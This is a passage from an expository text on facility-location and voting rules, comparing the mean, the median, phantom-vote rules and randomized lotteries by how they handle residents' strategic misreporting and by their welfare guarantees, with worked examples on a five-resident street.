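The average has some appeal even though it gives residents a reason to lie. If one resident moves 2 to the left and another moves 2 to the right, it seems reasonable for the facility to stay put. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, show that with equally weighted residents, the average is the only rule that always has this property and follows unanimous wishes. They contrast this property with a principle that suits the median, which is that two newcomers at opposite ends of the street should cancel out. No rule that follows unanimous wishes can satisfy both principles.

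Renault and Trannoy ask where the facility ends up if residents may report only positions on the street and everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no resident can gain by changing their own. With five residents, a resident who lives at x needs to report 5x minus the sum of the other reports to put the facility at x. If that number is below 0, the best report is 0, and if it is above 10, the best report is 10.

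On the five-resident street, the residents at 1, 2 and 3 report 0 and those at 9 and 10 report 10. The facility goes to 20/5 = 4. The resident at 3 still wants it farther left but can't report less than 0.

No other site is an equilibrium. If y is an equilibrium site, everyone to the right of y reports 10 and everyone to the left reports 0. So y must be at least 10 times the share of residents who live to the right of y, and at most 10 times the share who live at y or to the right. As y increases, both shares fall or stay the same, so only one site can meet both conditions. Renault and Trannoy add that no group can benefit all its members by changing its reports.

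The equilibrium site is always the median of the true homes and phantom votes at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If two residents live at 10 and three at 0, nobody can gain by exaggerating, and the average puts the facility at 4, so one phantom vote must be at 4. The same reasoning with one, three or four residents at 10 gives the phantom votes at 2, 6 and 8. For n residents, the phantom votes divide the street into n equal parts.

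A planner who is happy with 4 can therefore use the phantom votes directly and let residents report honestly. Residents then also don't have to predict each other's reports. If the resident at 3 lived at 4.5 instead, the equilibrium site under the average rule would be 4.5, but this resident would have to report 2.5 to get it, and would need to know everyone else's reports to work that out.

### How far exaggeration moves the average

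Renault and Trannoy also work out how far the equilibrium can be from the true mean in a large population. Measure positions as fractions of the street's length, and let y be the equilibrium site and μ the mean home. A share y of the residents then lives beyond y. Their homes are at least y and at most 1, while everyone else's are at least 0 and at most y. The mean must therefore satisfy

y² ≤ μ ≤ 2y − y².

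Solving for y gives

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

If the mean home location is 5 on a street from 0 to 10, exaggerated reports can move the facility no lower than 2.93 and no higher than 7.07 under the averaging rule. With the same mean, the median home could be anywhere on the street. For means between 2.5 and 7.5, the range of possible locations for the exaggerated average lies inside the range for the median.

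The comparison is less favourable near the ends. If the mean is at 1, the exaggerated average can be as high as 3.16, but the median can't be above 2. People near the middle of the street can exaggerate a lot in one direction, while those near 0 have almost no room to exaggerate in the other. Renault and Trannoy give an example in which 60% of residents are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other 40% are at 4. The mean is 2.8, the median is about 3.3, and the exaggerated average is 4, so the median is closer to the mean.

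Some tax systems work like an average vote. French firms must pay a training tax but may choose which schools and programmes receive it. If there are two possible recipients, each firm's vote is the fraction it gives to one of them, and its weight is its share of the total tax. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, usually give everything to a single institution. This matches the equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that firms are voting strategically, because giving to one school is also less work.

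### Dropping the most extreme reports

Another common remedy is to drop the most extreme reports before averaging. Figure skating and some financial benchmarks use versions of this. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, show that trimming removes the reason to exaggerate only when it leaves just the middle report.

If the planner drops the highest and lowest of the five reports, honest reports would put the facility at the mean of 2, 3 and 9, or about 4.67. But the residents at 1, 2 and 3 can again report 0, and those at 9 and 10 can report 10. Dropping one 0 and one 10 leaves 0, 0 and 10, so the facility goes to 3.33. This is the median of the true homes and phantom votes at 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. Dropping the two reports moves the facility from 4 towards the median home but does not make the reports more honest.

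This prediction requires a stronger notion of equilibrium than the prediction for the average rule. If all five residents reported 8, no single resident could move the trimmed mean, so those reports would be a Nash equilibrium. Louis and colleagues therefore consider only reports that no group can profitably change together. Honesty is always a best choice under the median rule, but a unanimous report of 8 is a Nash equilibrium under that rule too, even if nobody lives at 8.

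### Laboratory tests

In Louis and colleagues' experiment, 135 students at the University of Cyprus reported positions from 1 to 100 in groups of five. Each student had a home position and earned 100 points minus the distance from it to the chosen site. Everyone could see the others' homes and watch their reports change during the 20 to 25 seconds of voting. The site was the mean of the reports for a third of the students, the mean without the highest and lowest reports for another third, and the median for the rest. Nearly all played 80 rounds, with new groups each round.

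| Average distance | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the site to the equilibrium prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| From the site to where honest reports would put it | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| From the site to the median home | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| From a student's report to their home, all students | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |
| The same, for the student with the middle home | 16.98 | 14.27 | 2.78 |
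| The same, for the two students with the outermost homes | 18.68 | 16.79 | 18.60 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, the site was closer to the equilibrium prediction than to the honest outcome, and most reports were at one end of the scale. Students with the middle home were much more honest under the median rule, where their reports decided the site. Those with the outermost homes were no more honest than under the mean, but this did little harm because their exaggerations rarely affected the median.

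The distances between sites overstate what a planner should usually expect, because Louis and colleagues chose most of the home positions so that the three rules would give different results. When the median home is near the middle of the scale, all three rules choose nearly the same site. In the published version of the study, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) report that trimming promotes efficiency, measured by the average payoff. Payoffs in the experiment fell linearly with distance, so moving the site towards the median should raise the total payoff.

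Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested a harder problem. In Karlsruhe, 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. Half the groups used the mean of the proposals, and the others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100. Because of the scaling, the median rule is no longer strategy-proof, but a profitable lie is hard to find, and nobody in the experiment found one.

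Participants quickly learned to exaggerate under the mean. When they did not know what the others wanted, 21% of proposals were honest in the first round and 2% in the fifth, excluding cases where honesty was the equilibrium choice. About 36% of all proposals under the mean matched the equilibrium prediction exactly.

Under the median-based rule, only 19% of proposals were honest, although honesty was part of the expected equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles. Most of the dishonest proposals did not hurt the participants who made them. About 60% of all proposals were best replies if the others told the truth. When participants knew the others' wishes, those whose proposals could decide the result were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. Some participants said afterwards that they had "tried to irritate the others" when they did not know the others' wishes.

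The median-based rule still gave better results. With full information, 89% of its outcomes were Pareto optimal, compared with 65% under the mean. The average payoff per round was 39.27 points, compared with 33.33. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the participants' ideals so that both rules would lead to the same division in the expected equilibrium. The difference therefore came from how people behaved under each rule. The gap in points may not carry over to residents with concave utilities, because the participants' payoffs fell steeply near their ideals and then levelled off. But the median-based rule also gave a smaller total distance from the participants' ideals, a measure that does not depend on the payoff curve.

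Evidence from an earlier experiment is less clear. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants choose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes. According to Renault and Trannoy, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the outcome fell between the honest and the strategic one. Puppe and Rollmann cite the experiment as consistent with their own finding that many people understand how to manipulate the mean. Both descriptions can be true if many participants exaggerated but few voted for an extreme of the scale.

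A planner who uses the median rule can therefore expect a site close to the true median, but should not assume that each report shows where that resident lives. A resident at 10 who reports 4 gets the same site as by telling the truth, and so has no reason to be careful.

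## Measuring the welfare lost by using the median

On the five-resident street with squared costs, the median rule puts the facility at 3, where total cost is 90, compared with 70 at the mean. Using the median to get honest reports therefore raises total cost by 20 units, or 29% of the minimum. The loss may be larger on other streets, and the planner has to announce a rule before knowing where anyone lives.

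Computer scientists judge a rule by its *worst-case ratio*. For each arrangement of homes, they divide the rule's total cost by the lowest possible total cost. The worst-case ratio is the largest of these values. A ratio of 1 means the rule always finds the welfare peak.

### Squared costs

Let μ be the mean home, m the median home and σ² the average squared distance of the homes from the mean, so that σ is their standard deviation. With n residents, the lowest total cost is nσ², and building at m adds n(m − μ)². The median rule's total is therefore

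1 + (m − μ)²/σ²

times the minimum. On the five-resident street, σ² is 14 and the median is 2 away from the mean, which gives 1 + 4/14, or 1.29.

The ratio is never above 2, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean:

|μ − m| ≤ average of |xᵢ − m| ≤ average of |xᵢ − μ| ≤ σ.

The first inequality holds because homes to the left and right of m partly cancel in μ − m, but not in the average distance. The second holds because the median minimizes total distance, and the third because an average never exceeds the square root of the average of the squares.

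The ratio reaches 2 when half the residents live at 0 and half at 10. If the median rule breaks the tie to the left, it places the facility at 0, where the average squared distance is 50. At the mean, 5, the average is 25. With an odd number of residents, one group is larger and draws the mean towards it, so the ratio stays below 2. For five residents, the ratio is at most 5/3. It reaches this value with three homes at 0 and two at 10, where the total squared distance is 200 at the median and 120 at the mean.

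A ratio near 2 thus requires a town split into two nearly equal groups with almost nobody in between. A planner with population data can design for more likely arrangements. Still, the limit of 2 distinguishes the median from other strategy-proof rules. If one resident lives at 0 and the other n − 1 live at 10, a rule that always builds at the leftmost home produces a total cost n times the minimum.

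### Higher powers of distance

Feigenbaum and colleagues generalised the limit to any power p of at least 1. They measured a site by the *p-norm* of the distances, which is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. The median's p-norm is at most 2^(1−1/p) times the lowest possible. Without the root, the sum of p-th powers is at most 2^(p−1) times the lowest possible.

| Power p | Worst case, norm | Worst case, sum of powers | Five-resident street, norm | Five-resident street, sum of powers |
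|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 4 | 1.26 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 8 | 1.34 | 3.21 |
| limit as p grows | 2 | no limit | 1.56 | no limit |

The ratio for the sum of powers measures the welfare loss when p describes how each resident's welfare falls with distance. The norm, which is in units of distance, suits a planner who uses p to give extra weight to long walks. Using the norm's ratio in the first case can make a large loss look small. With p = 4, the sum of powers at the median can be eight times its minimum, while the norm's ratio is only 1.68.

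The proof pairs the leftmost resident with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. The median lies between the two homes of every pair. Suppose the homes of one pair are D apart.

- At the median, the pair's distances add up to D. A sum of p-th powers never exceeds the p-th power of the sum, so the pair's cost is at most D^p.
- At any site, the pair's distances add up to at least D. Because the cost is convex, the pair's cost is lowest when each walks D/2, and it is then 2(D/2)^p, or D^p/2^(p−1).

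So the pair's total cost at the median is at most 2^(p−1) times its total cost at any other site. Adding up the pairs gives the same limit for the whole street. If the number of residents is odd, the middle one has no partner, but their cost at the median is zero. Feigenbaum and colleagues split the argument into cases. This shorter version follows *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026).

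On the five-resident street, if each resident's loss is the squared distance to the facility, the pair at 1 and 10 loses at least 40.5 wherever the facility stands, and the pair at 2 and 9 loses at least 24.5. The total loss is therefore at least 65 at any site. The planner then knows, without finding the best site, that the total of 90 from building at 3 is at most about 1.38 times the minimum.

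The pairing works for any convex cost curve c that starts at zero, provided all residents share it. The ratio is then at most the largest value of

c(2d) / (2c(d)),

for d up to half the distance between the outermost homes. Halving the answer to the earlier question, about how many short trips are as much trouble as one twice as long, gives the planner an estimate. If the answer is never above three, the median costs at most 1.5 times the minimum. For the cost d + 0.1d², the limit is 1.31 when the outermost homes are 9 apart. On the five-resident street the actual ratio is 1.02, since total cost is 25 at the median and 24.5 at the peak.

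### Why no other deterministic rule does better

A *deterministic* rule always chooses the same site for the same reports. Feigenbaum and colleagues use a case with two residents to prove that no deterministic strategy-proof rule has a lower worst-case ratio than the median.

Suppose the residents live at 0 and 10 and p is greater than 1. Their total loss is 10^p if the facility is built at either home and 2 × 5^p if it is built halfway, so the ratio at either home is 2^(p−1). A rule with a lower worst-case ratio must build strictly between the homes, say at 6. Now suppose the second resident lives at 6 instead. By the same reasoning, the rule must build strictly between 0 and 6. But this resident can report 10 and bring the facility to their home at 6, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

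Feldman and Wilf extend the argument for squared distance to any even number of residents. Suppose half live at 0 and half at 6, and those at 6 switch one at a time to reporting 10. Under a strategy-proof rule, no switch can bring the facility closer to 6, or the person switching would gain. Yet after the last switch the facility is at 6, which is a contradiction.

The only assumption about preferences is that residents prefer a nearer site, so knowing the exact cost curve would not improve the guarantee. Unlike Moulin's theorem, this result also covers rules that treat residents unequally.

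### Letting chance choose the site

A planner can do better in the worst case by choosing the site partly at random. The simplest lottery draws one resident and builds at that resident's home. Feldman and Wilf show that its expected total squared distance is exactly twice the minimum for every arrangement of homes. The squared distance from the drawn home to the mean is σ² on average, so the lottery adds an average of nσ² to the minimum total, which is also nσ². On the five-resident street, the totals at the five homes are 150, 115, 90, 150 and 195, which average 140.

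Feldman and Wilf then mix this lottery with the mean, placing the facility at the mean with probability 1/2 and at a random resident's home otherwise. The expected total is always 1.5 times the minimum, and they prove that no strategy-proof lottery has a lower worst-case ratio.

The lottery has a better worst case than the median, but it may not do better on most streets. In the example, its expected total is 105, compared with 90 for the median. The lottery's expected total is lower only when the median is more than about 0.71 standard deviations from the mean. With three residents at 0 and two at 10, it is 180, compared with 200 for the median.

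Procaccia and Tennenholtz designed the *left-right-middle rule* to limit the greatest distance anyone has to walk. It places the facility at the leftmost or rightmost home with probability 1/4 each, and halfway between them with probability 1/2. The greatest distance is half the gap between the outermost homes if the facility is at the midpoint, and the whole gap if it is at either end. The expected greatest distance is therefore 1.5 times the minimum, which is again the best that a strategy-proof lottery can guarantee. In the example it is 6.75, compared with 7 for the median and 4.5 for the midpoint.

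Feldman and Wilf explain why people report honestly under both lotteries. They start with rules, such as the median, the leftmost home or one fixed resident's home, under which a misreport either leaves the site where it is or moves it directly away from the person who lied. With probability 1/2 the planner draws one of these rules and uses its site. Otherwise the planner uses the average of all their sites, weighted by each rule's chance of being drawn. Suppose a lie moves the separate sites by 1 unit on average. If the planner draws a single rule, the liar walks 1 unit farther on average. If the planner uses the average site, that site moves by at most 1 unit, so the liar saves at most 1 unit. The two cases are equally likely, so lying cannot reduce the expected distance.

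Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to beat the median for higher powers by choosing at random between the best site for the given power and the residents' homes. They found that for whole-number powers above 2, this method does not improve on the median's worst case. To keep reporting honest, the probability of using the best site must fall towards zero as the population grows.

Chan and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using the mean for every power p, although the mean is guaranteed to be the best site only when p = 2. With the mean, Feldman and Wilf's lottery has a worst-case ratio for the norm of at most 1.42 when p = 3 and 1.55 when p = 4, compared with 1.59 and 1.68 for the median. The lottery's advantage disappears as p grows.

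When p = 2, the lottery's ratio for the norm is about 1.21, slightly less than 1.22, the square root of its 1.5 ratio for the sum of squared distances. For a deterministic rule, the square root of the ratio for the sum is exactly the ratio for the norm, but for a lottery the expected root is generally smaller than the root of the expected sum.

### Lotteries when residents' own costs are squared

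The proof that residents report honestly under these lotteries assumes that they want to minimize their expected distance from the facility. Under that assumption, a unit saved on one possible walk offsets a unit added to another that is equally likely. If residents instead want to minimize their expected squared distance, saving a unit on a long walk matters more than adding one to a short walk, and a resident can gain by lying.

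If the resident at 9 reports 10 in Feldman and Wilf's lottery, the mean moves from 5 to 5.2, so this resident's walk to it falls from 4 to 3.8. But there is then a 1/10 chance that the planner builds at the false address, 1 unit from the resident's door.

| Resident at 9 | Reports 9 | Reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected distance | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Expected squared distance | 23.00 | 22.32 |

A resident who minds distance itself is indifferent, while one who minds squared distance gains. More generally, exaggerating by a small amount δ brings a gain proportional to δ and a loss proportional to δ², so anyone who does not live at the mean and has room to exaggerate gains from some small lie. The left-right-middle rule has the same weakness, since the resident at 1 can reduce an expected squared distance of 30.4 to 28.5 by reporting 0.

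Concave costs also let residents gain by misreporting if the planner accepts any number as a report. With square-root costs, the resident at 3 can report −7 and bring the mean to 3, which takes 0.71 off their expected cost and adds only 0.32.

The lottery's guarantee also fails when residents lie. Suppose everyone has squared costs and the planner accepts only positions from 0 to 10. In the only Nash equilibrium on the five-resident street, the residents at 1 and 2 report 0, the resident at 3 reports 1.67, and those at 9 and 10 report 10. The expected total is then 127, or 1.81 times the minimum. With no limit on reports, each resident claims to live twice as far from the mean as they do. The mean doesn't change, but the randomly chosen reports are so far from it that the expected total rises to three times the minimum, which is worse than the median's worst case.

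The ratio of 1.5 therefore applies when the planner gives extra weight to long walks but residents care only about expected distance. It does not apply if the squared distances describe the residents' own welfare. Feldman and Wilf leave open the case where each resident's loss is convex in distance, and Feigenbaum and colleagues call the assumption that loss equals distance very restrictive. The median rule's limit of 2 holds whether the squares reflect the planner's weighting or the residents' welfare.

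Drawing a home at random also gives residents no reason to lie, because a report matters only when the planner draws it, and then the truth is the best report. But lotteries of this kind offer little protection for the worst-off. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) credits Procaccia and Tennenholtz with showing that if honesty must be best for every outcome of the draw, the ratio for the greatest distance cannot fall substantially below 2.

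### Ratios of costs and ratios of utilities

Every ratio depends on where the scale has its zero. A resident's loss is zero when the facility is at their home, and total loss on the five-resident street is 90 at the median and 70 at the mean, a ratio of 1.29. If the planner instead gives each resident a utility of 100 minus the squared distance, total utility is 410 at the median and 430 at the mean, a ratio of 1.05. The sites and the residents' losses are the same in both calculations.

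Cost ratios give the most weight to towns where almost nobody has a cost at the best site. If all five homes were ten times closer together, the ratio would still be 1.29, but the loss from using the median would shrink from 20 units to 0.2. The difference between the two totals does not depend on where zero is set on the cost scale, so the planner should report it along with the ratio. With squared costs on a street of length 10, the median rule never loses more than 25 units per resident.

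### The worst-off resident

The choice of scale also affects which rule looks best for the person with the longest walk. Walsh (2024), in *Approximate Mechanism Design for Facility Location with Multiple Objectives*, defines utility as 1 minus the distance, measured as a share of the street's length. At the best site, the worst-off resident has a utility of at least 1/2, so no ratio becomes large merely because the best value is close to zero.

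On this scale the median's worst-case ratio is unbounded. With one resident at each end of the street, the median places the facility at one of the two homes and leaves the other resident with a utility of zero, while the midpoint would give both 1/2. The best deterministic rule for the lowest utility puts all the phantom votes at the middle of the street. Its worst-case ratio is 1.5, for example when the homes are at 5 and 10. The rule then places the facility at 5, which gives the resident at 10 a utility of 1/2, while a site at 7.5 would give both residents 3/4.

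The left-right-middle rule does worse than this deterministic rule because half the time it builds at an outermost home. Walsh improves the left-right-middle rule by first moving any outermost home outside the middle third of the street to the nearer edge of that third. If everyone lives to one side of the middle third, the improved rule builds at the home closest to that third. No strategy-proof lottery has a better worst-case ratio for the lowest utility.

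| Rule | Expected greatest distance in the example | Worst-case ratio, greatest distance | Worst-case ratio, lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7 | 2 | no limit |
| All phantom votes at 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Left-right-middle | 6.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Left-right-middle, moved into the middle third | 5.58 | 2 | 1.33 |

The left-right-middle rule has the best guarantee for the greatest distance, but in the example it gives a longer expected walk than two of the other rules. A planner who knows that the homes span most of the street would do better with phantom votes at 5, which also give residents no reason to misreport, whatever the shape of their cost functions.

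Barak and Talgam-Cohen point out that "the worst-off resident" can mean two things when a lottery chooses the site. The planner can average the longest walk over the possible draws, or average each resident's walk and take the longest average. The ratio of 1.5 for left-right-middle uses the first measure. Under the second, a coin toss between the leftmost and rightmost homes has a ratio of 1, the best possible. Every resident's expected distance is then half the gap between those homes, and no site can give both outermost residents less than that.

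In the example, the coin toss gives all five residents an expected distance of 4.5, but somebody walks 9 whichever way the coin lands. Building at 5.5 would give the two outermost residents a certain distance of 4.5 and the other three shorter walks. The lottery's advantage over the midpoint is that residents can't gain by lying about where they live. This holds for all single-peaked preferences, because a lie can never bring either end closer to the liar's home. The ratio of 1, however, depends on linear cost. If personal costs are squared, the outermost residents have an expected cost of 40.5, twice the 20.25 they would have at 5.5.

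Lotteries lose much of their advantage when the facility can go anywhere in a plane instead of along a line. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that no strategy-proof lottery can then bring the ratio for the expected greatest distance below about 1.605. With many dimensions, the ratio cannot fall much below 2 on either measure, and always placing the facility at the same resident's home already guarantees 2. *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* (2026) and *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (2026) also study the greatest distance in settings other than the line.

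### Equality between residents

A planner may also care about how evenly benefits are spread across all residents, not just about how the worst-off person fares. Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, measures this with the Gini index, which is the average difference between two residents' utilities divided by twice the average utility. The index is 0 when everyone has the same utility.

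Walsh applies the index to utilities because applying it to distances can favour long walks for everyone. Suppose ten residents live at 5, one at 0 and one at 10. Building at 0 makes the distances proportionally more equal than building at 5, but the ten residents at 5 then walk 5 units instead of none.

No strategy-proof rule has a finite worst-case ratio for the Gini index. With two residents, the midpoint brings the index to 0, so any rule with a finite ratio must always build there. But if the residents live at 0 and 5, the second can report 10 and move the facility from 2.5 to 5, where they live. Walsh therefore uses 1 minus the index, which is 1 under perfect equality. On that measure, the median's worst-case ratio is 2, and left-right-middle's is at least 4/3.

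Walsh gives a worst-case ratio of 6/5 for phantom votes at the middle of the street and proves that no deterministic rule that is anonymous, Pareto optimal and strategy-proof can do better. This rule's worst-case ratio is actually slightly higher than 6/5. With three residents at 0 and two at 5, the rule builds at 5, which gives three residents a utility of 1/2 and two a utility of 1. One minus the Gini index is then 29/35. A site at 2.5 would give everyone the same utility and raise this to 1, so the ratio is 35/29, or about 1.207. Since the rule gives every resident a utility between 1/2 and 1, the ratio cannot exceed (1 + √2)/2, which is also about 1.207. The rule is still very close to the best possible.

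On the five-resident street, moving the facility from the median to 5 lowers the Gini index from 0.22 to 0.09. If utility falls in proportion to distance, the move also lowers total utility on Walsh's scale from 3.4 to 3.2.

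## Coming closer to the peak with population data or payments

When each resident's loss is their squared distance from the facility, the median rule gives the five residents a total loss of 90, although the lowest possible total is 70. A planner has two ways to narrow that gap without giving residents a reason to lie. The planner can use data on where people tend to live to decide where to put the phantom votes. Or, if residents can pay money, the planner can charge each of them for the harm their report does to the others.

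### Where to put each phantom vote

The n − 1 phantom votes, numbered from left to right, are a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. The facility goes to aₖ exactly when k residents live above aₖ and the other n − k live below it. On any other street, a slight shift in aₖ does not move the facility. The planner can therefore choose each phantom vote separately, considering only the streets where the facility goes to that vote.

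With squared costs, total cost is lowest at the mean home and rises with the squared distance from it. The planner doesn't know the mean in advance, but does know that on these streets k homes are above aₖ and n − k are below. The best position is the mean to expect given that information:

aₖ = E[mean home | k homes above aₖ and n − k below].

If the homes are independent draws from one distribution, let C(a) be the average home above a, and c(a) the average home below it. The condition becomes

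aₖ = (k/n)·C(aₖ) + (1 − k/n)·c(aₖ).

The unknown aₖ is on both sides of the equation because moving it changes which homes are above it. When all positions from 0 to 10 are equally likely, C(a) is (10 + a)/2 and c(a) is a/2, so the equation reduces to aₖ = 10k/n.

For five residents, this gives phantom votes at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the facility goes to 4. The average rule also puts it there when everyone exaggerates. Total squared distance at 4 is 75, so the rule removes three quarters of the median's excess over the minimum. Across many random streets, each with five homes placed uniformly at random between 0 and 10, the total averages 33.3 at the mean, 35.3 under this rule and 38.1 under the median.

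Better population data can bring the facility even closer to the peak. Suppose the planner knows that half of the homes in such towns are spread between 0 and 3 and half between 7 and 10. The average home is at 1.5 in the lower cluster and 8.5 in the upper one. With three residents in the lower cluster and two in the upper, their expected mean location is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 4.3. The planner puts the facility there, and total welfare is 72.45.

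Gershkov and colleagues give a condition under which the planner can solve for the phantom votes one by one and get them in the right order. It is enough that the logarithm of the distribution's density is concave, as it is for the uniform, normal and exponential distributions. The two-cluster town doesn't meet this condition, but the method still works there. When the centre is crowded, the method may not give a single solution. If half of all residents live at 5 and the rest are spread evenly along the street, the equation for a₂ has two solutions, 3.23 and 5.66, and the planner has to compare the expected cost at both.

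### Other cost curves

For other convex costs, the balance condition applies on average. On the streets where aₖ decides the site, the expected pull of the k residents above it must equal the expected pull of the n − k below. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, work this out for every power of distance. When homes are spread evenly and p is greater than 1, the phantom votes are at

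aₖ = 10 / (1 + ((n − k)/k)^(1/(p−1))).

The table applies the formula to five residents. The last two columns give total cost as a multiple of its minimum.

| Power p | Phantom votes | Site in the example | Total cost, this rule | Total cost, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.59, 3.08, 6.92, 9.41 | 3.08 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 3.33, 4.49, 5.51, 6.67 | 4.49 | 1.13 | 2.01 |
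| 4 | 3.86, 4.66, 5.34, 6.14 | 4.66 | 1.21 | 3.21 |

The rule for p = 1 is the ordinary median. As p grows, the phantom votes cluster around the middle of the street. They make little difference at p = 1.5, but at p = 4 they prevent most of the welfare loss from using the median.

Jennings and colleagues also prove that these positions minimise the largest total cost that any arrangement of homes can produce. With squared costs and five residents, that largest total is 120, when three residents live at 0 and two at 10. No site gives these residents a lower total, and the median rule would give 200. The phantom votes at 4 and 6 must be exactly there to keep the largest total at 120, but those at 2 and 8 could move a little without raising it.

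For a given distribution, the best aₖ depends only on the share k/n, so one curve describes the rule for a population of any size. The planner can announce that curve before knowing how many people will reply. Jennings and colleagues show that, as a result, two neighbourhoods that would separately choose the same site also choose it together, and no resident can gain by staying out of the survey.

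With evenly spaced phantom votes, the planner can place the facility without calculating a median. It goes at the highest position y for which at least a fraction y/10 of residents report y or more. On the five-resident street that is 4, since two of the five live at 4 or above. Jennings and colleagues add that this is the only strategy-proof rule that builds at the mean whenever every resident lives at one of the street's two ends.

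### Voting on one site after another

The successive votes described earlier, with a majority requirement that falls from left to right, can carry out any of these rules. Gershkov and colleagues also show how to set the requirements when the planner has a short list of sites and wants to maximize expected welfare.

Suppose the permitted plots are at 1.5, 4.6 and 7, costs are squared distances, and homes are equally likely to be anywhere on the street. Residents below 3.05, halfway between the first two plots, prefer the first to the second. The planner must decide how many such residents are enough to justify stopping at the first plot.

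- With three residents below 3.05 and two above, the expected mean is 0.6 × 1.525 + 0.4 × 6.525 = 3.525. That is nearer to 4.6, so three votes should not be enough.
- With four below and one above, the expected mean is 2.525, which is nearer to 1.5. Four votes should be enough.

The same calculation at 5.8, halfway between the second and third plots, shows that the plot at 4.6 needs three votes. If neither vote passes, the facility goes to the third plot, at 7.

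In the example, the residents at 1, 2 and 3 vote for the plot at 1.5, but their three votes are one fewer than required. They also vote for the plot at 4.6, where three votes are enough. The total squared distance is 70.8 at 4.6, compared with 131.25 at 1.5 and 90 at 7. If each step had required only a simple majority, the process would have stopped at 1.5, the worst of the three plots.

If the other residents keep voting yes once they have done so, a resident's no to an early site will not make the process run past the site they like best. When the resident's vote is decisive, the early site is one yes vote short without it. Its other supporters keep voting yes at later sites, and the number of yes votes required never rises, so the resident's own yes is enough to stop the process at their favourite. Honest voting is therefore the best reply to others who vote this way. This guarantee is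 slightly weaker than strategy-proofness, which holds whatever the others do.

The number of possible rules grows quickly. In 1991, 658 members of the German parliament chose among four options for the capital of the reunited country. Gershkov and colleagues count 47,698,420 sets of majority requirements that would have treated members equally, followed unanimous wishes and encouraged honesty. They suggest that in practice lowering the requirement just once during the vote already improves on a fixed majority. They also cite a proposal for the European Central Bank under which larger changes in interest rates would need larger majorities.

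### Large towns

As the population grows, the best phantom-vote rule loses less and less welfare per resident compared with the true peak. Gershkov and colleagues explain this by comparing the rule with a much cruder one, which in a large town almost always builds at the best site for the expected distribution. Putting all the phantom votes at that site gives a strategy-proof rule of this kind. In a large town the actual distribution is close to the expected one, so even this cruder rule loses little per resident, and the best phantom-vote rule does at least as well.

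The median does not always have this advantage. Suppose homes thin out steadily from the left end of the street until there are none at 10. In a large town, the mean home is then at 3.33 and the median at 2.93. With squared costs, the median rule loses 0.16 per resident, no matter how large the town grows. Phantom votes chosen for this distribution move the site to 3.33.

In the model described earlier, where only groups can affect the outcome, Hellwig finds that the rules groups cannot manipulate are exactly those a planner can run as a series of yes-or-no votes between neighbouring sites, where the requirement for moving up to the next site never falls as the votes proceed. A planner who adopts successive voting for a large town can therefore still use any rule that groups cannot manipulate.

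### If the planner has the wrong distribution

Phantom votes don't depend on the reports, so residents have no reason to lie even if the planner has misjudged where people live. The facility also stays between the outermost homes. But the error reduces the welfare gain, and the rule can do worse than the median.

In the town where homes thin out to the right, a planner who wrongly assumed an even spread would build at 3.82. The loss would be 0.24 per resident, compared with 0.16 for the median. Having more residents wouldn't help, because the error comes from the phantom votes rather than the sample of residents.

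The result on a single street is weak evidence of whether the planner's assumption was good. If the planner expected homes to thin out to the right, the phantom votes for five residents would be at 1.40, 2.96, 4.75 and 6.94, and the facility would go to 3 on the example street. If the planner expected them to thin out to the left, it would go to 5.25, where total cost is only 70.3. Neither expectation describes homes at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 very well, but the second happens to place the facility well.

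Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, study what a planner can guarantee when the distribution is unknown. In their example, occupants of a building report their ideal temperatures, and the manager wants the mean ideal temperature of the population they represent. For very large samples on a scale from 0 to 10, the median can be up to 5 away from that mean. With evenly spaced phantom votes, the distance is at most 2.5, and no strategy-proof rule that treats people equally and stays within the range of the reports has a better guarantee.

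The limit of 2.5 follows from the earlier bounds on the exaggerated average, because evenly spaced phantom votes lead to the same site as the exaggerated average. If positions are measured as fractions of the street, those bounds mean that the site y is at most y − y² from the mean, and y − y² is never more than 1/4. The gap reaches this limit when half of the residents live at 0 and half at the middle of the street.

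The planner can keep this guarantee and still make some use of population data. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a range of phantom distributions achieves it. For example, half of the phantom votes must lie on each side of 5, and at most a third may lie below 2.5. Within this range, the planner can move phantom votes towards where people probably live. The town where homes thin out to the right needs a larger shift than the range allows, because half of its phantom votes would lie below 3.82.

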